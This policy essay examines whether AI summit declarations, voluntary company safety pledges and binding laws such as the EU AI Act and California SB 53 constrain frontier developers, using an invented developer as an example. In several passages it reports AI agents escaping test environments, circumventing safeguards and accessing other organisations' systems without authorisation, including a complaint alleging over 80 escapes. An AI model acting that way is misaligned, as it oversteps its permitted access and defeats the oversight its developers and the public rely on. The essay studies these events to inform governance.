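> A developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish and follow a plan for measuring, monitoring and reducing the model's dangerous capabilities. The plan must name the test results that would stop a release. The developer must publish the plan, and any change to it, at least 30 days before releasing the model. The safety authority may inspect the developer's records and appoint an independent auditor. For a breach, it may fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover and suspend the model's release until the developer has corrected the breach.

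The new wording replaces "all relevant actors" with a group of companies that a lawyer could identify, and drops "context-appropriate", which let each company decide how much to disclose. Tarnfield would have to publish its plan by 14 February for a release on 15 March 2028, and it could no longer loosen its biology threshold on 1 March to meet that date. If it did, the authority could stop the release.

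The rule would also need, among other things, a definition of dangerous capabilities, a right of appeal, and an authority with enough skilled staff to read the plans. A national legislature would then have to pass the rule.

Each addition would probably have led some governments not to sign. The compute and revenue thresholds would determine which countries' companies had to comply, and inspection would give officials access to commercial and possibly military secrets. The US and China were unlikely to both accept this at Bletchley, where they had two days and had never before discussed frontier AI in that setting. They probably both signed because the wording was vague.

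### From severe risk to access, and partly back

The UK called its meeting an AI Safety Summit, France held an AI Action Summit, and India held an AI Impact Summit. The texts also changed. The word "risk" appears nearly 20 times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement of 2025, and never in the New Delhi declaration, which also doesn't contain the words "safety" or "transparency". The texts differ in length, so the counts are only a rough guide, but a difference this large reflects a real change of subject.

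The summits' agenda began to widen beyond safety at Seoul, where ministers treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals. They wrote about energy use, workers' skills and access to AI for small companies as well as about weapons. The Paris statement covered safety in one paragraph near the end. Governments there launched a platform for public-interest AI, discussed AI's energy use at a summit for the first time, and supported new observatories to study its effects on jobs.

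The New Delhi summit put more emphasis on investment and adoption. The governments organised their declaration around seven themes, including skills, science and economic growth, and took note of a charter for spreading access to AI. The headline figure was a $200 billion boost, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). Companies also made commitments there, including one on evidence about how people use AI and how it affects jobs (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026).

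The growing number of participants partly explains this. Most of the 90 countries at New Delhi have no company that trains frontier models, and India's summit was the first in the series held in the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in a speech against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", in which most developing nations are "left out in the cold". A health minister who cannot afford the best models may reasonably care more about access than about how a Californian company tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. But the same minister would have to respond if those tests failed and an epidemic followed, so the need for access is a good reason to broaden the agenda but not to drop safety from it.

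Governments turned back to safety after the break-ins of summer 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued on 21 September, described AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call, which asked for mandatory testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September, and the Paris Call followed in November.

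The return to safety is only partial. The September leaders wanted compulsory tests, whereas the developers in the Paris Call agreed to support outside evaluation where appropriate. One likely reason is that companies had to sign the November text as well as governments. Only nine governments backed it on the day after the meeting, a tenth of the number of countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The signatories said they aimed to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", so they brought safety back partly as a condition for using more AI.

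### What the declarations have achieved

Critics argue that declarations let governments appear to act while they put off legislation. According to Stanciuc, CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, and the table supports this for all five texts. The loss of the thresholds is also good evidence for the critics' argument. Ministers from 27 countries described a specific piece of work and roughly when they hoped to finish it, but the next summit's text left it out.

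It is much harder to show that declarations delay law. South Korea hosted a summit in May 2024 and had a binding AI law in force by January 2026. The EU signed the Bletchley Declaration while it was still negotiating the AI Act, and went on to finish the Act. The UK hosted the Bletchley summit and still has no frontier-model law, but it might not have had one without the summit either. A government that does not want to legislate can quote the New Delhi passage on voluntary measures, but that would not prove that the passage influenced its decision.

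Defenders of the summits point to their results rather than to the promises made there. The clearest example is the *International AI Safety Report*. The British government told Parliament that the results of the Bletchley summit included a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, where ministers resolved to support later editions.

The report's influence on law can also be traced in at least one case. The California Report borrowed the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from it, and SB 53 drew on the California Report. Work begun at Bletchley thus reached American legislators as an argument for acting early, though this doesn't show that any particular duty came from there. SB 53's compute threshold predates the summit, since President Biden's executive order had already used it.

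Government testing institutes are another documented result. The UK launched what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. At Seoul, leaders expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of such institutes. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) slightly overstated this as an agreement to launch one. The network now exists, and its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, no longer includes the word "safety". The Paris Call gives it a role in making test results comparable between countries.

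Some of the practical cooperation takes place between pairs of countries. In October 2026, the British and Canadian institutes renewed a partnership under which they share information about frontier risks and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). These plans are modest, but unlike most of the declarations, they name two organisations that can carry them out. Nobody can tell whether the institutes would exist without the summits. The Bletchley Declaration mentions only "relevant public sector capability", so the governments that used the occasion to set up the institutes deserve more credit than the text does.

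The evidence for a shared vocabulary is mixed. The Bletchley governments defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day, and the AI Act uses the same test to define its top tier. European lawmakers may have borrowed from Bletchley, or many of the same experts may have advised on both, as CSIS's account of "coevolution" would suggest. But terms that carry legal consequences are still defined differently, as with risks and reportable incidents in European and Californian law.

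Defenders also value declarations because they can bring together states that would not sign a treaty. The US and China are both listed as signatories to the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but the two texts are very different. At Bletchley, they agreed that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and that developers had a strong responsibility to prevent it. This was a substantial agreement about the danger, though it did not specify what anyone had to do. At New Delhi, they agreed on little more than the importance of security and the usefulness of voluntary measures.

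Neither the US nor China has signed the Paris Call, and the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the divide between them is growing. The next opportunity for an agreement that includes both may come in 2027, when the UK holds the presidency of the G20, to which they both belong. The British Prime Minister's Office announced in *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) that AI would top the agenda and that the UK would seek to advance work on international standards. If the UK wants the US and China to sign the result, it may have to accept wording closer to Bletchley's than to that of the Paris Call.

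## Have companies kept their voluntary promises?

Companies have mostly kept their promises to publish safety documents, although some were late and two well-known signatories still had no published safety framework in June 2026. Their record is worse on promises that could stop a release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Outsiders know much less about whether companies follow the rules they publish, because most assessments score the documents rather than companies' conduct.

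### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have the longest record. Sixteen companies made them at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies joined by February 2025, and CSIS counts 20 in all. Each agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to set its own thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

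The G7 countries issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. A reporting framework followed in February 2025. Companies that take part fill in a questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes their answers in full. Companies describe what they do, so a company can complete the questionnaire honestly and still have weak practices.

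The newest of the three is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It is also called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The two-page accord describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety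 commitments*.

According to Stan, who lists xAI as SpaceX, the accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed with the administration on the following dates.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
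| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet and review compliance |

All these dates are still in the future, so nobody can yet say whether the companies have met them. Two of the promises will be hard to break. The companies set no date for auditors to finish, so a company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December will have kept its promise even if the audit takes three years. A company that "aims" to hold a board meeting in January can still say it tried if the meeting takes place in June.

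### Who published what they promised

The first check on the Seoul pledge came on 19 February 2025, just after the Paris summit, when the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. The group compared what the original 16 companies had promised with what they had done, and found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the pledge.

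METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives a more favorable picture. By March 2025 it listed 12 companies with published frameworks, which leaves eight of the 20 signatories without one. The two findings are compatible because METR listed any company that had a framework, including xAI, which had published a draft, while the Midas Project looked at each part of the promise. Neither list shows whether a company did what its framework described.

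The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts chosen by the institute graded the companies on 37 indicators, using a scale from 0 to 4.3 on which 4.0 is an A. The table also includes scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Signed at Seoul? | Published a framework? | Filed a Hiroshima report? | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
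|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | No | No (outside the G7) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No (outside the G7) | Not graded | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No (outside the G7) | 0.37 | 0.47 |
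| Mistral | Yes | No | No | Not graded | 0.33 |

Mistral and Z.ai are the clearest cases of a broken commitment. Both signed the Seoul pledge to publish a framework, and neither had done so 16 months after the deadline. Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have a framework that only the AI Office has seen, but that would not fulfil the Seoul pledge.

Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers decide which safety controls to build in. This might be a fair complaint about Mistral's grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework, since Meta published one while it was still releasing open-weight models.

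The Hiroshima column is harder to interpret. Only three of the six companies based in G7 countries filed a report, but taking part is voluntary, so Meta, xAI and Mistral did not necessarily break a promise by not filing. Filing a report shows that a company was willing to answer the questions in public, but not that its answers were complete or correct.

Some indicators in the overall scores cover the quality of companies' published promises and policies, as judged by experts. Others are closer to conduct, such as how a model performs on safety benchmarks, whether outsiders tested it before release, and how the company responded to serious incidents. A company's score can therefore rise while its promises get weaker. Six of the seven companies graded in both years improved, although the reviewers complained in 2026 that the leading companies were retreating from their commitments. The institute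 also added indicators between the two editions, so small changes in score mean little.

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, so it is not a neutral scorer, and Axios points out that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an open letter, backed by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably oppose that ban and still test its models carefully. The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, so the exact effect of these two is unknown, but they probably can't explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

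### How much the frameworks commit companies to

A company can easily publish a framework that promises very little. In December 2025, six researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed how much 12 of the frameworks promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent.

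The low scores depend on the criteria, which come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study. SaferAI was therefore applying its own idea of a good framework. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees can check them.

A more convincing result is the "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice on each point in the 12 frameworks. Suppose one company scores 80 percent on identifying risks and 0 on audits, while another scores 0 and 60. With equal weights, their averages are 40 and 30 percent, but a company that copied the better practice in each area would score 70. For the real frameworks, the ceiling was 54 percent, three times the median score. Companies can't easily call the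 commitments they are missing impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each of them.

The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the ceiling was 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Companies have less excuse for the lack of internal audit than for weak risk thresholds, because banks and airlines have long known how to run internal audits, while nobody is yet sure how to measure the risk from a frontier model.

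Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, which makes these promises almost impossible to break.

Stelling and colleagues measured which commitments appear in the documents, not how good those commitments are, and they warn that the documents may not reflect what companies do. A company would score badly if it tested its models thoroughly but wrote little down, and well if it had a long framework that its staff ignored.

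SaferAI also rates the companies' frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. These ratings too measure published promises. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on frameworks, but its own reviewers set the grades. Anthropic ranked first in that section, with a B-minus, and had also ranked first in SaferAI's study. Because both assessments rest partly on the same method, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent assessments would give.

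### Do companies follow their own rules?

When the Seoul pledge came out, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, called it close to the best commitment possible. But the post also said that hardly anyone paid attention to what was in the companies' policies or whether the companies followed them. SaferAI and others have since examined what the policies contain, but whether companies follow them still gets little attention.

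The AI Safety Index includes some evidence of how companies behaved. Its reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial, like Tarnfield's invented biology trial, on the main model under review. OpenAI disclosed that its model had been widely used inside the company before outsiders finished testing it. Neither finding shows a broken promise unless the company had promised otherwise, but both are better evidence about safety than the length of a framework. Even for this evidence, the institute had to rely mostly on companies' own accounts, and it concedes that it "must assume official reports are truthful".

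Such an index can miss a lot. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment using evidence up to 3 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in in July. According to Duball, The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the break-in, and that executives had called for faster testing. The newspaper had seen company emails, which no outside reviewer could have used in June. OpenAI may still have deserved first place, since the ranking only compares it with eight other companies.

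Disclosing incidents counts partly in the companies' favour. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. These are failures of control, but the public knows about them because the companies reported them. Judging companies only by their number of known incidents would favour those that don't disclose them.

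### Anthropic's weaker pledge and its restraint over Mythos

The best-documented case of a weakened commitment is at Anthropic, the company with the highest scores. In February 2026 it published version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. The new version replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. The SaferAI study came out two months before version 3.0, so Anthropic's score of 34 percent applies to an older version.

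Other companies have made similar changes. The index's reviewers found that OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had weakened its own. Stelling and colleagues had already found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification.

There is a serious argument for companies promising to pause only if their competitors do too. If only the most careful company stops, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But such promises can end up binding no one. Suppose five companies each promise to pause if the other four do. If one refuses to pause, all five can continue without breaking their promises, so the least cautious company determines whether any of them has to stop.

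The Seoul commitments make no exception for competitors' actions, so a company that adds one to its framework has weakened its 2024 promise. It would break that promise outright only if it went ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep below its own threshold. No assessment described here has established that a company did this, and it would be hard to prove because most of the thresholds are vague.

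In April 2026, two months after loosening its policy, Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release. The model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. In June it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, but a US export control order soon interrupted access.

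This is roughly what a safety framework is supposed to achieve. Anthropic found a dangerous capability, limited access and waited about two months until it had safeguards, giving up some early sales. In a June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but was less sure of its practical advantage in finding them. The danger was therefore real, though it may have been smaller than the headlines suggested.

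The Mythos decision shows that a company can hold back a valuable model when no law requires it to, but it can't show that a written pledge was the cause, since Anthropic had just weakened its pledge. The company also had selfish reasons for caution, because a large attack carried out with Mythos would have ruined its reputation and exposed it to lawsuits. Nobody knows whether it would have waited if a competitor had already been selling an equally capable model, which is the situation where its promise is weakest under the new policy.

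### Do pledges adapt faster than law?

Defenders of voluntary pledges argue that companies can agree on and revise them much faster than a legislature can pass a law, and the record supports this. Twelve companies had published frameworks within ten months of the Seoul summit, before either the EU or California required one. The White House accord calls for outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before the first law to require yearly audits, in Illinois, starts requiring them. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a self-regulation standard, though he thinks it leaves some questions unanswered.

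Companies have also used this flexibility to improve their frameworks. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models to its framework, and Anthropic now commits to third-party audits. But the Future of Life Institute notes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe. The laws probably caused some of this improvement, and nobody has separated their effect from that of the voluntary promises.

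The usual objection to voluntary pledges is that they bind only the companies that sign them. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft and Amazon, which both published frameworks after Seoul, did not sign the White House accord. An attacker can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so a pledge that covers most developers may give much less protection than its coverage suggests.

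The pledges have not firmly bound even the companies that signed them. Mistral and Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline and faced no formal penalty. Four of the leading developers loosened their promises to pause as their models were becoming more dangerous. Companies can remove rules from their frameworks as quickly as they can add new risks, and they are most likely to remove rules that would delay a profitable release.

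Bengio made a milder version of this point in 2024, when he welcomed the Seoul companies' promise to halt extremely risky models but told Computer Weekly that regulation would have to accompany it (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Duball's article on the White House accord quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants legal liability and regulation to change the race between developers. A rule that applied to all developers would at least remove the excuse that a competitor might not pause.

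Pledges still seem useful for trying out practices that lawmakers do not yet know how to write into law, such as letting evaluators work inside the company. They are much less suited to commitments that a company will want to break when they matter. The six signatories of the White House accord partly accept this, acknowledging in its text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

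## What can law compel that a declaration cannot?

Under a law, officials can force a developer to hand over evidence, reduce a risk, withdraw a model and pay a fine. A summit declaration gives nobody these powers. The EU's AI Office has had all of them since 2 August 2026, although by late November it seems to have used only the power to demand information. California sued OpenAI that month, but under consumer protection and public nuisance laws far older than SB 53.

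### What makes a duty enforceable?

A judge can enforce a duty only if the law makes clear who owes it and what they must do. The law must also set a penalty for breaches, give someone the authority to act on them, and provide a way to bring disputes to court. A duty that lacks one of these may be binding but have little effect. For instance, smaller frontier developers in California must publish a report on each model, but the attorney general cannot use SB 53 to fine them if they don't.

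| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Providers of general-purpose models | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Six named companies |
| Example of a duty | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Follow the published safety framework | Engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Who can act on a breach? | AI Office | Attorney general | Nobody |
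| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None |
| Route to court | The company can appeal against a fine | The attorney general must sue | None in the accord |

The White House accord is more precise than the AI Act in the first two rows, so a broken promise is easier to spot. But the accord gives nobody the power to act on it.

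The EU and California differ over who has to go to court. In the EU, the Commission decides on a fine itself, after telling the company its preliminary findings and hearing its reply. A company that disagrees can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In California, the attorney general has to convince a judge before the company owes anything.

### The AI Office's powers

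Suppose the AI Office suspects that Tarnfield, the invented developer, left two bad biology trials out of the model report it sent to Brussels. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can demand the records of every trial by a set date. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing such a request. It can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, so Tarnfield could be fined for hiding the trials even if its model turned out to be safe.

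If the records don't settle the matter, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Tarnfield would have to give them access, which can extend to source code. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk before anyone is hurt, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

When the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it "request" that a provider meet its documentation duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Despite the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. For Tarnfield, a restriction might mean offering the model only to vetted laboratories, while a withdrawal would take it off sale across the EU. A recall would work only if the model ran on Tarnfield's own servers.

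### What would a fine cost?

For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the largest EU fine would be:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The American maximums do not depend on the company's size. The table treats one dollar as equal to one euro, which makes little difference at this scale.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of turnover | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €600 million | 3 percent | 11 days |
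| California, per violation | $1 million | 0.005 percent | 26 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, first violation (from 2027) | $1 million | 0.005 percent | 26 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations (from 2027) | $3 million | 0.015 percent | 79 minutes |

The EU's alternative maximum fine of €15 million matters for smaller companies, because a provider with a turnover of €200 million could be fined 7.5 percent of its turnover.

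The Commission will not always impose the maximum, since it has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. The American totals could be higher than those in the table, because SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. If Tarnfield sold a model for 30 days without the filter its framework required, a court might count one violation or 30, for a maximum of $1 million or $30 million.

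The size of a fine is only part of what deters a company. If Tarnfield cared about nothing but money, it would compare its gain from breaking a rule with the expected fine:

expected fine = probability of having to pay × amount

Suppose skipping a safety trial lets Tarnfield release a model a month early and earn an extra €50 million. If it has a 5 percent chance of paying the full €600 million fine, the expected fine is €30 million, so skipping the trial is still profitable. At 10 percent, the expected fine is €60 million, which is more than Tarnfield would gain. Doubling the chance that inspectors find and prove a breach therefore deters Tarnfield as much as doubling the fine. In California, skipping the trial would be profitable even if Tarnfield were certain to pay the fine for a single violation.

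An order to withdraw a model can cost more than the fine. If Tarnfield earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, its sales there would be €5 billion a year, or about €96 million a week. Losing those sales for a little over six weeks would cost as much as the maximum fine, though the loss would be smaller if customers went back to an older Tarnfield model. A withdrawal also takes away the advantage of being on the market first, which is what makes cutting corners attractive.

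California's $1 million penalty may deter more than its size suggests, because companies also care about their reputations. If a court found that Tarnfield had broken its own safety framework, some business customers might leave, and victims of a later attack could cite the finding in a claim for damages. There is no court record yet to test this deterrent effect.

### The EU's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office now expects providers to have drafted their documentation and either signed the Code of Practice or complied in another way. It also asked providers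 of models with systemic risk about their safety duties under Article 55.

More than 30 providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. One set of questions covered safety, and the other covered copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had not taken part in voluntary talks with the Office or had not published a summary of their training content.

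The Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their agents during the summer. It had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). This is the clearest European example so far of something a declaration cannot do, which is to let an authority insist on more than companies choose to disclose.

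The Commission later asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to a Rapporteur article that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape a test environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute its scope. OpenAI has described the models as experimental, which would help it argue that the Act's research exclusion applies. But one of them was Sol, the company's flagship, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts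 Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The exclusion probably would not cover a model that OpenAI had already released in Europe.

At least a court can settle this dispute. Nobody could bring a case to find out what the Bletchley Declaration meant by "context-appropriate transparency".

The AI Office's evaluation unit is small for the job. Stan reports that it had 36 staff in late July, or about one for each provider that received a request. A rough calculation shows what they could manage. Suppose a team of five spends 20 working days on each of the Code's four named risks:

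5 × 20 × 4 = 400 person-days per model

If each of the 36 works 220 days a year, the unit has 7,920 person-days, enough for about 20 models if it did nothing else. That might cover the major releases of five large developers, but it would leave no time to read safety frameworks, follow up incidents or check the other providers. The Office can bring in outside experts, and Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and reports from companies that build on the models, which may help it find problems without testing everything.

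In November, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders in an open letter to go beyond asking questions and use the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. Researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the call. Uuk reports that they also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, for example about compute and test results.

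The second demand is stronger. The Office had held its powers for less than four months, and a fine that ignored a company's right to reply could easily fail on appeal. But if the Office cannot check the answers to its questions, a company risks little by lying.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

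The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a civil code section on public nuisance. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community shares. The title page does not cite SB 53. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, quotes the complaint's description of the case as an action to enforce "California's consumer protection laws" and end the nuisance.

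The choice of laws is understandable, because the break-in may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53 and that law's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants more than civil penalties from OpenAI. It is asking for court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any resulting profits.

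The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" business practice, so California could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 without suing under it. But the case does not test SB 53 directly, so a victory for California would not show that the new law works.

The state is also asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, the maximum would be:

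80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation. On that basis, the maximum penalty for misleading a million customers would be $5 billion. A judge would be unlikely to impose that much, but an old law with a small penalty per violation can expose a company to a larger total penalty than SB 53 does.

According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but disclosed only 27 cases publicly. The two totals may rest on different definitions, and the court has not ruled on either. If they are comparable, investigators learned of at least 53 incidents that the public did not. Bonta's office had served an investigative subpoena on the company on 30 September. A subpoena gives a company good reason to answer fully, though it is unclear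 whether OpenAI gave the number in response to this one.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. Its objection to being singled out has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents too, but it does not address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

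A wider complaint from other plaintiffs, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The four organisations behind it include Public Citizen, a consumer group. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, but private plaintiffs can seek court orders under the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property. An advocacy group may struggle to show such a loss.

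Several states without a frontier-model law have also started seeking information. On 24 August, Alabama issued a subpoena about the break-in, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

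General laws therefore give states some power over frontier developers even if their legislatures never pass an AI bill. But they are a poor substitute for safety duties because they apply mostly after something has gone wrong or a company has deceived people. The Unfair Competition Law, for example, does not require Tarnfield to run a biology trial.

### When a pledge gains legal force

The line between law and voluntary promises is less clear than the five features of an enforceable duty make it seem. The main example is the EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily. The Commission cannot fine a signatory simply for departing from the Code. To fine Tarnfield, the Commission would have to show a breach of the AI Act itself.

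Signing still has legal consequences. The Act lets providers rely on the Code to show that they comply, at least until formal European standards replace it. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take a company's commitments under the Code into account. Signing therefore gives a company a recognised way to defend itself and the AI Office a detailed description of what the company should be doing. If Tarnfield dropped the Code's checks on who can access its weights, it would need a good explanation of how it was still protecting them.

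The Act also lets the Commission turn a promise into an obligation. Before requesting measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider of a model with systemic risk. If the provider offers to reduce the risk in a particular way, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Tarnfield, for example, might offer to keep its biology filter running and retest it every three months. Once the Commission had made this offer binding by formal decision, Tarnfield would no longer be free to withdraw it.

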